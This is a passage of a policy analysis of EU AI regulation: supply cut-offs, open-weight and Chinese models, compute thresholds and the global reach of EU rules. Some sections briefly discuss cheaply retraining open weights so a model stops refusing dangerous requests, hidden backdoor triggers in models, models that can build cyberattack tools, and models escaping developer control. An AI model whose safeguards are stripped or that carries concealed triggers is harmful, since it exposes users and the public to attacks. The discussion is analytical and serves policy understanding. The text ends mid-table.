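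How likely the Commission is to act depends on how much exclusion would harm Europeans. Italy showed in 2023 that a temporary exclusion can work. At the end of March, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The service returned about four weeks later, after OpenAI had given users more information and a way to object to the use of their data for training. ChatGPT was then four months old, and few organisations depended on it. The same step across the EU today would affect most Europeans who use chatbots, as well as many products whose makers don't mention that they rely on OpenAI's models.

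A threat of exclusion is more believable if customers have a good substitute and the breach is easy to prove. It is also more believable if it targets a single model. If the Commission restricted only a developer's newest release, customers could stay on the previous version, as Anthropic's did in June, while the developer would lose sales of the product it most wanted to sell. The threat is least believable against a supplier whose models run inside thousands of European products, particularly if the US government might respond with tariffs or restrictions of its own.

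The threat of exclusion from the EU market also has no force against a company that has decided not to sell there. In June, a Commission ban on Fable 5 would have changed nothing because the model was already unavailable in the EU. Good alternatives would therefore reduce the harm from a foreign cut-off and make it easier for the Commission to exclude a supplier that broke the rules.

### Preparing for a cut-off

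A second supplier is the cheapest protection against a cutoff. It would have been enough in June, when OpenAI's and Google's models kept running. Anthropic's older models would also have been enough. If an order covered all American frontier models, a customer would need a European or open-weight fallback.

An alternative is useful only if the customer has tested it. Lawyers at Greenberg Traurig advise companies to find every connection to a frontier model, including those that suppliers have built into other software. Tools that automatically adopt the newest model need particular attention, because they could have moved a company to Fable 5 on 9 June and stopped working on 12 June. Before switching to a substitute, a company should also check whether its promises to customers, data-handling rules or industry regulations require a new review.

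To keep a fallback ready, the start-up behind the Lyon tool would have to repeat its 500-record test on a second model. Each round takes about 42 hours of a doctor's time, so testing every three months would take roughly 170 hours a year, or about €17,000 at €100 an hour. Even a small company could probably afford that. Capacity may be harder to secure. If thousands of customers leave one supplier on the same evening, the others may not have enough chips for all of them, and a customer that wants guaranteed capacity has to pay for it all year.

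Contracts offer limited protection. A hospital can negotiate a refund, help with moving to another supplier and advance notice. But a supplier can't promise to disobey its own government, and a notice clause is little use when the supplier itself gets little warning of the order. "Is informed" letters are also confidential, so a supplier may not be free to explain why the service has stopped. Only the American government could reliably promise continued supply, through an agreement with other states.

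### What would European alternatives cost?

European politicians mostly responded to the shutdown by calling for Europe to have its own models and computing power. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls infrastructure can unplug it. The Commission had presented its European Technological Sovereignty Package on 3 June, nine days before the order. According to *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026), the package aims for €422 billion of investment over ten years in chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software. One of its two main bills, the Cloud and AI Development Act, is meant to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years.

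That is about €42 billion a year, close to what American cloud companies already invest in Europe. The Commission has not yet decided where the money will come from. Tripling today's 12 gigawatts would give the EU 36 gigawatts, a little less than the United States has now. The United States will keep building in the meantime.

The plans for public purchasing are more modest. About 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European sovereignty, and suppliers from anywhere could compete for the rest. Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist who leads an initiative for European technology, called the package "very feeble" and said the Commission had weakened it under American pressure. A stricter rule would guarantee European companies more customers, but public bodies would have to pay more or accept weaker services until those companies caught up. If the aim is to insure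 against a cut-off, it makes sense to apply the strict standard first to services that can't stop, such as hospitals and power grids. Covering even 10% of contracts might then give quite a lot of protection.

The EU also plans AI "gigafactories", computing centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each. At the realistic speed used earlier for Nvidia's H100 chips, one such centre would perform 10^25 operations, the AI Act's threshold, in about three days and ten times as many in a month. That is enough to train a serious model, although its developers would also need data, experienced researchers and customers.

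Mistral is the obvious candidate to use a new data centre, but its models lag behind American ones. In June it was reportedly in talks to raise $3.5 billion at a valuation of $23.2 billion, while investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May. A data centre alone would not close a gap that large. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposes pooling computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and the UK, which would spread the cost.

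Spending on this scale could also make Europe more dependent on American suppliers. American companies design most advanced AI chips, so much of any data centre budget goes to Nvidia or one of its American competitors. American cloud companies, which already dominate the European market, may well build and run much of the new capacity. The US government can also restrict chip exports. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that capped exports of advanced chips to many countries, including EU members such as Poland. The Trump administration dropped it that May.

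This is a good argument against measuring independence in gigawatts, but a weaker one against owning chips. A government can stop future deliveries, but it can't easily switch off chips that a European company already has. Those chips would keep running for years, although they would gradually fall behind newer ones and might miss software updates. Europe would have time to respond, whereas Anthropic's customers had a few hours.

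Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions* that Austria urged the EU to explore hosting the company. Servers in Vienna would change little if Anthropic remained American, because the June order covered access by foreigners everywhere. To move its whole business, Anthropic would have to take its model weights and much of its staff out of the United States. Washington could try to block the move, since weights are the clearest case of a technology that export controls can cover.

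Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, questions whether Europe should join the race. She told Nolan that if European models were only a few percentage points behind, closing the gap might not justify the cost, and that she would rather see smaller models that need less computing power. Such models are sensible insurance for much everyday work. A hospital could summarise its records with a slightly weaker model for three weeks if it had tested the model beforehand. ENISA has a harder problem, because it has to help defend European networks against attackers who may be using the best model they can get.

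## Can a region control models whose weights anyone can download?

A company with its own copy of an open-weight model would have kept access to it during the June cut-off, because no supplier can switch that copy off. A regulator can't recall every copy, but a region can regulate companies within its reach that host the model or build products on it. It has very little influence over people abroad who run the model on their own machines.

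The Commission's power to have a model withdrawn works well when the model is offered through an API, because the developer can block access from Europe within hours. The developer of an open-weight model could take down its download page, and other platforms could delete their copies. But anyone who had already downloaded the model could keep using it or upload it again under another name.

### Italy's action against DeepSeek

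The Chinese developer DeepSeek offers a chatbot and also publishes its models' weights. On 28 January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data the chatbot collected and whether the company stored the data in China. The app was missing from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the next day, and on 30 January the authority announced that it had blocked the service, according to Reuters' *Italy's privacy watchdog blocks Chinese AI app DeepSeek* (2025). Techzine's *Italy blocks Chinese DeepSeek over privacy concerns* reports that DeepSeek had replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it.

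The block was incomplete even for the chatbot. Shortly afterwards, Longo observed in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* that the website still worked and that people who had already installed the app could still use it.

The order also had no effect on downloaded copies of the model. Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing* explains that the order barred DeepSeek from collecting, processing or storing Italian users' data until the company had resolved the authority's concerns. A firm in Turin that ran DeepSeek's weights on its own computers could keep using the model because it sent the company no data. The firm was responsible under data protection law for its own use of the model, as with any other software.

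The order could still serve its purpose, because the authority was worried about personal data going to China, and running the model in Turin avoids that. But if the concern had been the model's ability to help with cyberattacks, blocking the app would have achieved almost nothing. The authority was still investigating DeepSeek when Bird & Bird's lawyers wrote about the case in 2025, and public reports don't make clear whether the investigation has ended or the order still applies.

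### The AI Act's exemption for open-source models

The AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from preparing technical documentation for the AI Office, giving documentation to companies that build on the model, and appointing an authorised representative in the EU, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, because the weights reveal little about either. The July 2026 amendments kept the exemption, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

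To qualify, the developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, and the licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model free of charge. A licence fails this test if it forbids commercial use or requires companies with many users to obtain a separate licence. The developer may still sell optional extras, such as technical support.

These conditions could soon matter for Chinese developers. In a November report on Chinese models, two US House committees, the Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China (2026), write that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. On the Commission's reading, a developer that releases a model under such a licence would lose the exemption and, if based outside the EU, would need a European representative.

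The exemption is based on the assumption that people can examine an open model for themselves, which is partly true. But the start-up behind the Lyon tool may have no right to the documentation that a closed-model supplier would have to give it. The AI Office may also have nobody in Europe to contact about a small foreign developer's model.

Open-weight models with systemic risk get no exemption. The developer of such a model can't monitor or update other people's copies, so it has to assess and reduce risks mostly before release.

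### When someone who changes a model becomes its provider

Suppose a company in Turin modifies a model that took 3 × 10^24 operations to train. Under the Commission's one-third rule, the company would become the provider of the modified version if its changes took more than 10^24 operations. At the speed assumed earlier, 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take more than nine months to do that much computation, so ordinary fine-tuning falls far below the limit.

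If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the Commission instead uses a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models. The new provider has to document only its own changes, but if the original model had systemic risk, it also takes on the strict tier's duties.

The rule is a poor guide to danger because removing safeguards takes little computation. The House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China put the cost of removing them from a recent Chinese model at a few thousand dollars. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, $3,000 buys 1,200 hours, or about 1.7 × 10^21 operations, roughly a two-thousandth of the rule's 3.3 × 10^24 limit.

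The Commission has some room to respond because it calls the one-third rule indicative. The underlying test is whether a change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and removing the safeguards from a very capable model could meet it. The guidelines also imply that the original developer should foresee the effects of smaller modifications, so its own risk assessment would include how easily others can remove the safeguards.

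### Do Chinese developers comply?

Little is publicly known about whether Chinese developers comply with the Act. No major Chinese developer has signed the Code of Practice, but signing is voluntary, so this doesn't show that any of them has broken the law. The Commission expects companies that haven't signed to explain how they comply, for example by comparing their own measures with the code's. It also warns them to expect more requests for information.

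The AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those fall short, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. These exchanges are largely confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a Chinese developer is cooperating or ignoring the office's letters.

Some well-known models also don't have to comply yet. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so it has until August 2027 to make the model comply. R1 is probably outside the strict tier too. DeepSeek reported training the underlying model on 14.8 trillion text fragments, with 37 billion weights active for each. By the rule of thumb used earlier, this comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold.

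### How efficiency undermines the threshold

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same level of ability with less computation. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If a capability takes 10^25 operations today, then after t years it would take

C(t) = 10^25 / 6^t

operations. After two years that is 10^25 / 36, or about 2.8 × 10^23, far below the strict tier's threshold. A thousand H100s could perform that many operations in about eight days. After roughly two years and seven months the figure would fall below 10^23, the level above which the Commission normally treats a language model as general-purpose at all.

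These estimates are uncertain, and progress may be slower for some abilities than for others. Ansari uses a rate of about threefold a year, which gives 1.1 × 10^24 operations after two years, about a ninth of the threshold. Ansari adds that developers can make up for less training by using more computation for each answer, for instance by having the model attempt a problem many times and choosing the best attempt.

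The Commission can place a model below the threshold in the strict tier if it concludes that the model is as capable as the leading ones or has a comparable impact. It can also change the threshold. Individual designation works well for an unusually efficient new model, provided the AI Office's small staff notices the model in time, which for an open-weight model means before release.

The AI Act's systemic-risk rules work less well for older capabilities that become cheap. A model is compared with the most advanced models of the day, and the Commission's guidelines say that this level isn't fixed. In two years, a model with today's best hacking abilities may look ordinary beside the newest ones, yet still be good enough to break into a hospital's network. The Commission could try to designate it as a systemic-risk model because of its impact, but a dangerous model may have few registered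 users.

The threshold also covers models that are no longer near the frontier. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were expected to exceed it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. Raising it would spare the developers of these older models, but it would also increase the number of capable models that escape the automatic presumption.

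### Who uses Chinese open-weight models?

The best evidence on business use comes from the House committees' seven-month investigation of three American companies: Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), one version handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 to run.

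Airbnb and DoorDash have paid Chinese developers nothing, so spending or revenue figures would miss their use of Chinese AI. The House committees don't accuse Airbnb, DoorDash or Cursor of breaking the law in the parts of the report reviewed in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

The committees found that the models are cheap, easy to adapt and close to the frontier, and that no American open-weight model offers the same combination. In July, the House Select Committee on China had already acknowledged in *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026) that companies may have sound commercial reasons to use them.

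No one seems to have done a comparable investigation of European companies, which have the same reasons to use these models and whose downloads are just as hard to trace. Europeans may also use Chinese models through American products without knowing it. For example, a traveller from Porto who asks Airbnb's assistant about a refund could get an answer from Qwen.

### Independence and its risks

The committees compare the trend to the spread of equipment from the Chinese company Huawei in American phone networks, which Congress later paid billions of dollars to replace. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* their warning that removing the models could also take years. DoorDash estimates that removing one model embedded in a larger system would take six months. That is a serious disruption, but a company that knows where it uses a model can replace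 it far more easily than a phone company can replace its masts. The committees argue more convincingly that developers can adapt and rename a model until customers no longer know where it came from.

A European company that runs its own copy of a model avoids many of the problems of a remote service. Its data can stay on its own machines. Nobody can change the model without its knowledge, so the Lyon start-up's test results would stay valid until the start-up changed something itself. The company can also examine the model's internal workings, which API customers can't. But it has to supply the chips and staff, and no supplier will fix the model overnight if someone finds a flaw.

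Running a model locally does not remove whatever its developer trained into it. In an April letter to Airbnb, the House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China warned that Chinese models censor and manipulate information to comply with Chinese law. Such censorship matters a great deal in a tool that answers schoolchildren's questions about Taiwan, but hardly at all in one that sorts refund requests. Hidden triggers, which are inputs that set off concealed behavior, are harder to detect. Access to the weights helps testers look for them, but failing to find any doesn't prove that there are none.

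Future supply is uncertain too. The committees say that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses with state support and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. Companies could keep the copies they have, but those would become outdated. An American or European open-weight model would offer the same independence with less exposure to Beijing. In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open-weight models, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

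The most serious danger comes from attackers, whichever models European companies choose to use. The committees report that an American developer tested the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu in September and found that it could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The US government can't take the Zhipu model away from users as it could take Fable 5 away from customers in June.

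The committees also point to South Korea, where an attacker broke into several of the largest banks within days in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The committees call this an early warning. The break-ins are a warning about the spread of such models, but they are little evidence of the risks of using Qwen for customer service, since a ban on Chinese models in Korean banks would not have stopped the attacker.

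### Which controls still work?

The controls that remain depend on who runs the model. Ansari rated 13 of 20 controls as adequate against an ordinary user with few resources. These 13 include account checks, request limits and filters on the model's answers.

The controls are much weaker against the model's operator. Nine are adequate against an operator with few resources, two against one with moderate resources and none against a state. Most of the controls rely on logs, filters or limits on a commercial platform, and an operator with enough chips can leave that platform.

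Someone who has a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. However, if the altered model runs on a cloud company's servers, the company can still screen requests with a separate filter or close the customer's account.

The counts are rough because Ansari assigned the ratings and a second person checked only seven, agreeing on five. The study rates services from large commercial providers, so it probably makes self-hosted models look easier to control than they are. The table combines the study's findings with the legal powers described earlier.

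| Who runs the model | What the EU can use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud company with European customers | Customer checks, logs, separate filters and account closures | Customers can move the model to their own machines |
| A European company on its own machines | Rules for AI systems, data protection law and liability | Authorities may not know which model it uses |
| A foreign company selling a product in the EU | The same rules, and exclusion from the market | Fines are hard to collect if it has no assets in Europe |
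| A person or state abroad that sells nothing in the EU | Very little directly | Removing safeguards is cheap, and nobody has to cooperate |

For a hiring tool or a medical product, the first three rows cover most of what a regulator needs. A company in Tallinn that sorts job applications with Qwen will have the same duties under the high-risk rules as one that uses an American API, and authorities can fine it for failing to meet them.

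Cyberattacks from abroad belong in the last row. Ansari suggests controlling chips where controls on the model fail, but smaller models can run on ordinary computers, and millions of suitable chips are already in use. Europe therefore has to rely more on defence. Its banks and hospitals can use the same open-weight models to find flaws in their own software before attackers do, without needing a foreign government's permission.

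## Do EU rules shape AI in the rest of the world?

The EU has little power over people outside its market, but its rules could still spread if foreign companies or governments choose to adopt them. With AI, this has happened only partly. Developers can't easily limit a safety measure to Europe when it is built into the model, so some of the measures they take to comply probably reach users elsewhere. Foreign governments have adopted the EU's terminology far more often than its binding duties on developers.

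The law professor Anu Bradford named this kind of spread the Brussels effect in 2012. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) describes two forms of it. In the de facto form, companies apply EU standards to what they sell elsewhere, as Apple and Google did with the GDPR. In the de jure form, other governments write similar laws. Crum cites Brazil's data protection law and California's 2018 privacy act. A company can reverse a voluntary change at any time, but a law is binding, even on competitors that have never sold anything in Europe.

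### Bradford's conditions, applied to AI

Bradford expects the Brussels effect where a regulator has a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules and a preference for strict ones. It must also be hard for the companies or customers it regulates to move elsewhere, and making different versions of a product for different regions must cost more than applying one standard everywhere.

The EU is a large market, with 450 million consumers according to *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026), and developers have rarely withheld their best models from it. Europe's share of a company's sales matters as well as the market's absolute size, according to *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022). A company that earns half its profit in Europe has more reason to build all its products to European rules than one that earns a tenth there.

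The AI Office's capacity is harder to judge. It has strong legal powers but a small staff, though it still compares well with its counterparts abroad. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found eleven jurisdictions with a public body for evaluating AI models, and the AI Office was the only such body that could act on its findings.

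The EU's rules are also stricter than most, but other governments can impose strict limits too. In 2022 Siegmann and Anderljung thought a "Washington effect" unlikely because the United States probably wouldn't pass stricter legislation than the EU. In June 2026 the US government imposed a far harsher restriction on Anthropic's models without any new legislation, and the resulting safeguard now applies to Anthropic's customers in Europe.

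Moving out of the EU does little to help a developer escape the AI Act's duties, because they depend on where the developer sells a model. The developer could, however, postpone those duties by delaying a European release, or largely avoid them by keeping the model for internal use.

### What a company can confine to Europe

Most of the disagreement concerns the last condition. Siegmann and Anderljung describe two decisions that a company has to make, namely whether to stay in the EU and whether to offer the EU-compliant product elsewhere too. Let S be the yearly cost of keeping a separate version for the rest of the world, and L the profit the company would lose by applying EU rules there. A company that stays should offer one version everywhere when

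S > L

Suppose a developer makes a profit of €1 billion a year outside Europe. Telling users there that they are talking to a machine puts off a few and reduces that profit by 0.01%, or €100,000. Showing the notice only to Europeans takes a line of code and perhaps €20,000 a year in upkeep, so the developer should confine it to Europe. If limiting compliance to Europe instead required training a second model, at €100 million a year, it would be worthwhile only if using the EU version everywhere would reduce the developer's foreign profit by more than a tenth.

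On this reasoning, Siegmann and Anderljung expected notices to have only a weak effect abroad, unless customers saw them as a sign of quality. They were most confident of an effect on high-risk products that multinational companies sell, such as medical devices and software for managing workers. Building two versions of such a product may mean separating them early in development and maintaining both for years. They expected less effect on credit scoring and government uses, where suppliers tend to be regional.

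Their forecast for foundation models was more tentative. They published it three months before the release of ChatGPT, when the Commission's proposal contained no separate rules for such models. They thought a de facto effect was possible if developers couldn't comply without fundamentally changing the model and if the market for high-risk uses grew. The high-risk rules, for which they made their firmest predictions, won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so only the part of their forecast they were least sure of has been tested.

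Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard's Kennedy School, made the opposing case in an April 2026 essay summarised by Schwab and colleagues. He argues that the GDPR made companies rebuild the systems that store and process data, after which it made no economic sense to run a weaker parallel system for other countries. With AI, a company can sell the same trained model everywhere and change only the paperwork. European customers get full risk assessments and disclosures, while others get whatever their own law requires. This costs little because the model, the expensive part, is already built. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where the rules may eventually require changes to the model itself.

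M. V. Iradukunda of the ILINA Program, whom Schwab and colleagues also cite, thinks the exception covers most of what matters. Iradukunda expects the Code of Practice to become a worldwide baseline for the companies that signed it, because its safety measures apply to models and customising them for each market would be expensive.

Sorting typical measures by what it takes to confine them to Europe suggests that both arguments are right for some measures and wrong for others.

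| Measure | Can a developer confine it to Europe? | Likely effect elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot notices and labels | Yes, with a setting | Small |
| Filters on requests and answers | Yes, by account or location | Small, unless one filter is simpler to run |
| Documents for the AI Office | Yes | None, unless other regulators accept them |
| Further training to refuse requests | Yes, but it then has two models to test and run | Often the same model everywhere |
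| Leaving protected works out of the training data | Only by training a second model | The same model everywhere |
| Protecting the weights against theft | No, if one set of weights serves everyone | Full |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | No, because the results hold wherever the model runs | Full, if the developer acts on them |

If a Portuguese newspaper reserves its rights against text mining, a developer that respects this in order to sell in Europe also leaves the newspaper's articles out of the model it offers in Brazil. But if a test shows that the model could help someone build a weapon, the developer might add a filter and switch it on only for European accounts. The filter would then protect only some people, even though the test had revealed a danger to everyone. The developer would find this choice hard to defend after an accident, and that difficulty may protect Brazilians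 better than the cost of running two filters does.

Even the documents developers write for the EU's AI Office could be adopted elsewhere if they were useful enough. In his February article, Christoph imagines an evaluation summary in a fixed format that states which version of the model the evaluators tested, what access they had, how they tried to bring out its abilities and which hazards they covered. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could read it and decide whether to accept the result. If every developer writes a free-form report instead, each country will design its own template, and a developer might prepare five packages. Christoph expects the reusable summary to appeal most to countries that import AI. A government that wants its own evaluation industry may prefer a domestic system even if it costs more.

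### What twenty jurisdictions have put into law

The mapping by Schwab and colleagues, published in August 2026, is the best evidence on governments. It covers the EU and 19 others: France, Germany, Switzerland, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, India, Australia, Canada, Brazil, Chile, Peru, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Israel and the United Arab Emirates. None hosts a frontier developer by the study's definition, which excludes France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere because outside estimates put their models' training compute below 10^26 operations.

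The researchers searched official sources in June and July 2026 for laws, guidance, strategies and bills that deal with general-purpose AI or risks specific to it. They kept 101 documents and looked for provisions in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. For each provision, they recorded who bears the duty, how firm the wording is and whether the document is binding. They also recorded when a completed search found nothing in an area. They used language models to suggest much of the classification, a researcher checked every entry against the original text, and outside experts reviewed the results for each jurisdiction.

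Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three areas, but only 85 of the 382 provisions (22%) are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil has 18, while ten jurisdictions have none of their own.

The contrast is sharpest for duties on the companies that build models. Of 136 provisions on evaluation, six are binding, and only two of those apply to a model's developer, one in the AI Act and one in South Korea's AI law. In the sample, only the EU has a binding rule that requires developers to report serious incidents. The duties that other jurisdictions impose fall mostly on organisations they already supervise, such as banks, online platforms and public bodies.

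Definitions show the same pattern. The EU's term, "general-purpose AI", appears as the defined term in eight of the 52 definitions in the sample, and "generative AI" appears in 27. Except for South Korea, governments that borrowed from the AI Act adopted its list of high-risk uses but not its separate category for powerful models. Several countries may therefore apply EU-style rules to a hiring tool but not to the model it uses.

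The researchers built the study's categories partly from the AI Act, so the EU was bound to score well. They chose the jurisdictions deliberately, partly for the languages the team could read, and warn against generalising from them. They also recorded what documents require, which can differ from what happens. A Japanese expert told them that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", so a country with no binding AI law may still put a good deal of pressure on companies. The study's main limitation is that comparing laws at one point in time can't show where a government got its ideas.

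Chile's government redrafted its AI bill to follow the EU's AI Act closely, but universities, companies and civil society groups all opposed the text at public hearings. The administration that took office in March 2026 has not backed it. Brazil's bill has been before the legislature for more than three years. Kenya and Nigeria have drafted demanding duties for developers, but neither has passed them. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, singles out Peru as an enthusiastic imitator, with two AI laws and seventeen bills but little oversight. In Schwab and colleagues' data, Peru has a criminal prohibition and nothing in the other three areas.

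Switzerland has almost no rules of its own on general-purpose AI. An expert who reviewed the Swiss findings attributed this to reliance on the AI Act's reach abroad. Swiss companies that sell in the EU have to comply with the Act anyway. The Act therefore has some influence in Switzerland, but it gives users there no rights against developers.

The AI Act may not suit other countries that copy it. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (2025) calls the Act a "legal exoskeleton", with hard law around a softer body of technical standards, and finds it poorly designed for export. A country that copied the text without Europe's standards bodies would get mostly the hard law and few of the technical standards. Okolo and Raji report concerns that EU-style rules fit poorly where social norms, economies and enforcement capacity differ. The African Union's strategy shares some of the Act's language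 but classifies risks differently, with separate categories for environmental harm and for threats to African values. It also puts more emphasis on electronic waste and data centres' water use than the Act does.

### Did the EU cause the similarities?

Laws on frontier AI in South Korea, California and New York resemble the EU's in that they single out the most capable models and require developers to manage their risks, though the laws differ more in their details.

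| | EU | South Korea | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Above 10^25 operations, though the provider can contest the result | At least 10^26, and the model must also meet two other tests | Above 10^26 |
| Main duty | Test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks | Assess and manage risks | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Reporting incidents | To the AI Office, without undue delay | No duty in the AI law | To the state, normally within 15 days |

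A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is in the EU's strict tier but outside the other two. To fall in South Korea's tier, a model must also use state-of-the-art technology and have a serious potential impact.

The threshold is a clue to where the ideas came from. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used 10^26 operations for its reporting rules, before the EU had adopted its own figure. California lawmakers and South Korea used the same figure as the order. This doesn't prove that South Korea copied the United States, since 10^26 is a natural choice for anyone who wants to cover fewer models, but it is evidence against the EU as the source. New York's RAISE Act, signed by Governor Kathy Hochul in December 2025, follows California's law closely but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents.

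Companies' own safety frameworks are an even more likely common source. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Each sets out which dangerous abilities the company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. The EU's Code of Practice, which calls for much the same kind of document, appeared in July 2025. The basic idea therefore went from companies to regulators, with international summits in between.

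The EU added legal consequences. Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, calls the code the world's first major effort to turn high-level AI safety principles into enforceable measures. A company can rewrite a voluntary policy when a competitor pulls ahead, but a company that signed the code has promised the AI Office a framework and has to explain changes to that framework. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) adds that other governments could learn from how the EU drew up the code, including from its mistakes.

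Showing that the EU changed a company's behaviour worldwide requires finding a practice that the company adopted because of the Act and applied outside Europe without another law requiring it. Such cases are hard to identify from outside the company. California's law has applied to the largest American developers since January 2026, so a company that published a safety framework this year could have done so because of that law, the EU's Act or its own earlier policy. Siegmann and Anderljung saw the same difficulty with governments, which may adopt rules similar to the EU's only because they face the same problem.

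US state laws can also affect AI in Europe. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026*, a legal guide, notes that a US state's laws may apply to AI systems used in the EU if the provider has its headquarters in that state. California's law requires large developers to publish their frameworks, whereas much of what they send the EU's AI Office is confidential. Researchers in the EU may therefore learn more about an American model from California's law than from EU law.

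Federal law could extend this further. As of 4 December 2026, none of the three major proposals before Congress for regulating frontier AI (the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act) had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which the AI Act does not. If it passed, American officials would in practice decide when most frontier models became available to Europeans, because developers are unlikely to release a model abroad that they can't yet sell at home.

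### Pressure on Brussels

The US government has tried to weaken EU digital rules since Donald Trump returned to office in 2025. That April, its mission to the EU wrote to the Commission objecting to the draft Code of Practice. In August, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory. In December, the US Trade Representative named European companies that could face fees or restrictions in return, including SAP, Spotify and Mistral. These threats were mainly about digital taxes and the EU's laws on large platforms, but a fine on an American developer under the AI Act could easily bring the same response.

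Some companies have also resisted. Meta refused to sign the code, citing legal uncertainty and measures that went beyond the Act. xAI signed the safety chapter but objected to the rest as harmful to innovation. These refusals weaken Iradukunda's case that the code will become a global baseline, but only for those companies, and xAI accepted the part that matters most for users outside the EU.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws, and its changes to the AI Act became law in July 2026. They postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems and gave member states more time to set up sandboxes, which are supervised schemes for testing new AI systems. A new Article 2(13) lets the Commission limit the Act's requirements where sector-specific law protects people at least as well.

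The Commission's main reason for the delay was that companies would otherwise have had to follow rules before the technical standards for meeting them existed. The European standards bodies were indeed still drafting the standards in 2026 and hoped to publish them late in the year, even after emergency measures to speed up the work. The Commission also wanted to reduce costs and overlaps between laws. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a policy brief, supports this aim and describes the EU's digital laws as entangled and partly contradictory.

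Digital rights groups called the omnibus a rollback of protections that people had already won. Takshashila Institution's *Is Geopolitics Reversing the Brussels Effect* (2025) blames heavy lobbying by industry and member states, and argues that the race between the United States and China has reversed the Brussels effect. CEPA's *The Washington Effect* asks whether Europe was starting to follow America's lighter approach, but notes that the new Commission was already committed to competitiveness and simpler rules when it took office.

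American pressure probably made it easier to win support for delaying the high-risk rules, but many in Europe also wanted the delay. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report set the agenda on European competitiveness, wanted to pause those rules, according to Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*. European manufacturers and software companies would have borne much of the cost of complying with them. The EU did not postpone the duties for frontier models, which fall mostly on American companies, and it kept its power to fine. It also gave the AI Office new powers to inspect some AI systems. If Washington had dictated the changes, one would expect them to have eased the duties on frontier models rather than the high-risk rules.

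The omnibus did weaken the model rules in one respect. The Commission could previously give a code of practice general validity across the EU, which might have extended it to companies that had refused to sign. According to Schwab and colleagues, the amendments removed that power on the ground that codes "have limited legal effect". The Commission can still require Meta to comply with the Act, but it can no longer make the code the standard for all companies.

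## Which AI risks call for international coordination, and what speaks against it?

Cyberattacks, engineered pathogens, models that escape their developers' control and a race between developers abroad call for international coordination because no region can deal with them alone. A region can deal with most of the harm that AI does in hiring, lending or public services, since local law applies to the organisations that use it there. International rules could reduce the risks that regions can't handle alone, but they would limit what each government can decide for itself, take a long time to negotiate and give an advantage to anyone who secretly broke them.

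### What can one region solve alone?

The answer depends on where the harm occurs and whether anyone within the region's reach can prevent it.

| Problem | Can one region solve it alone? | Why |
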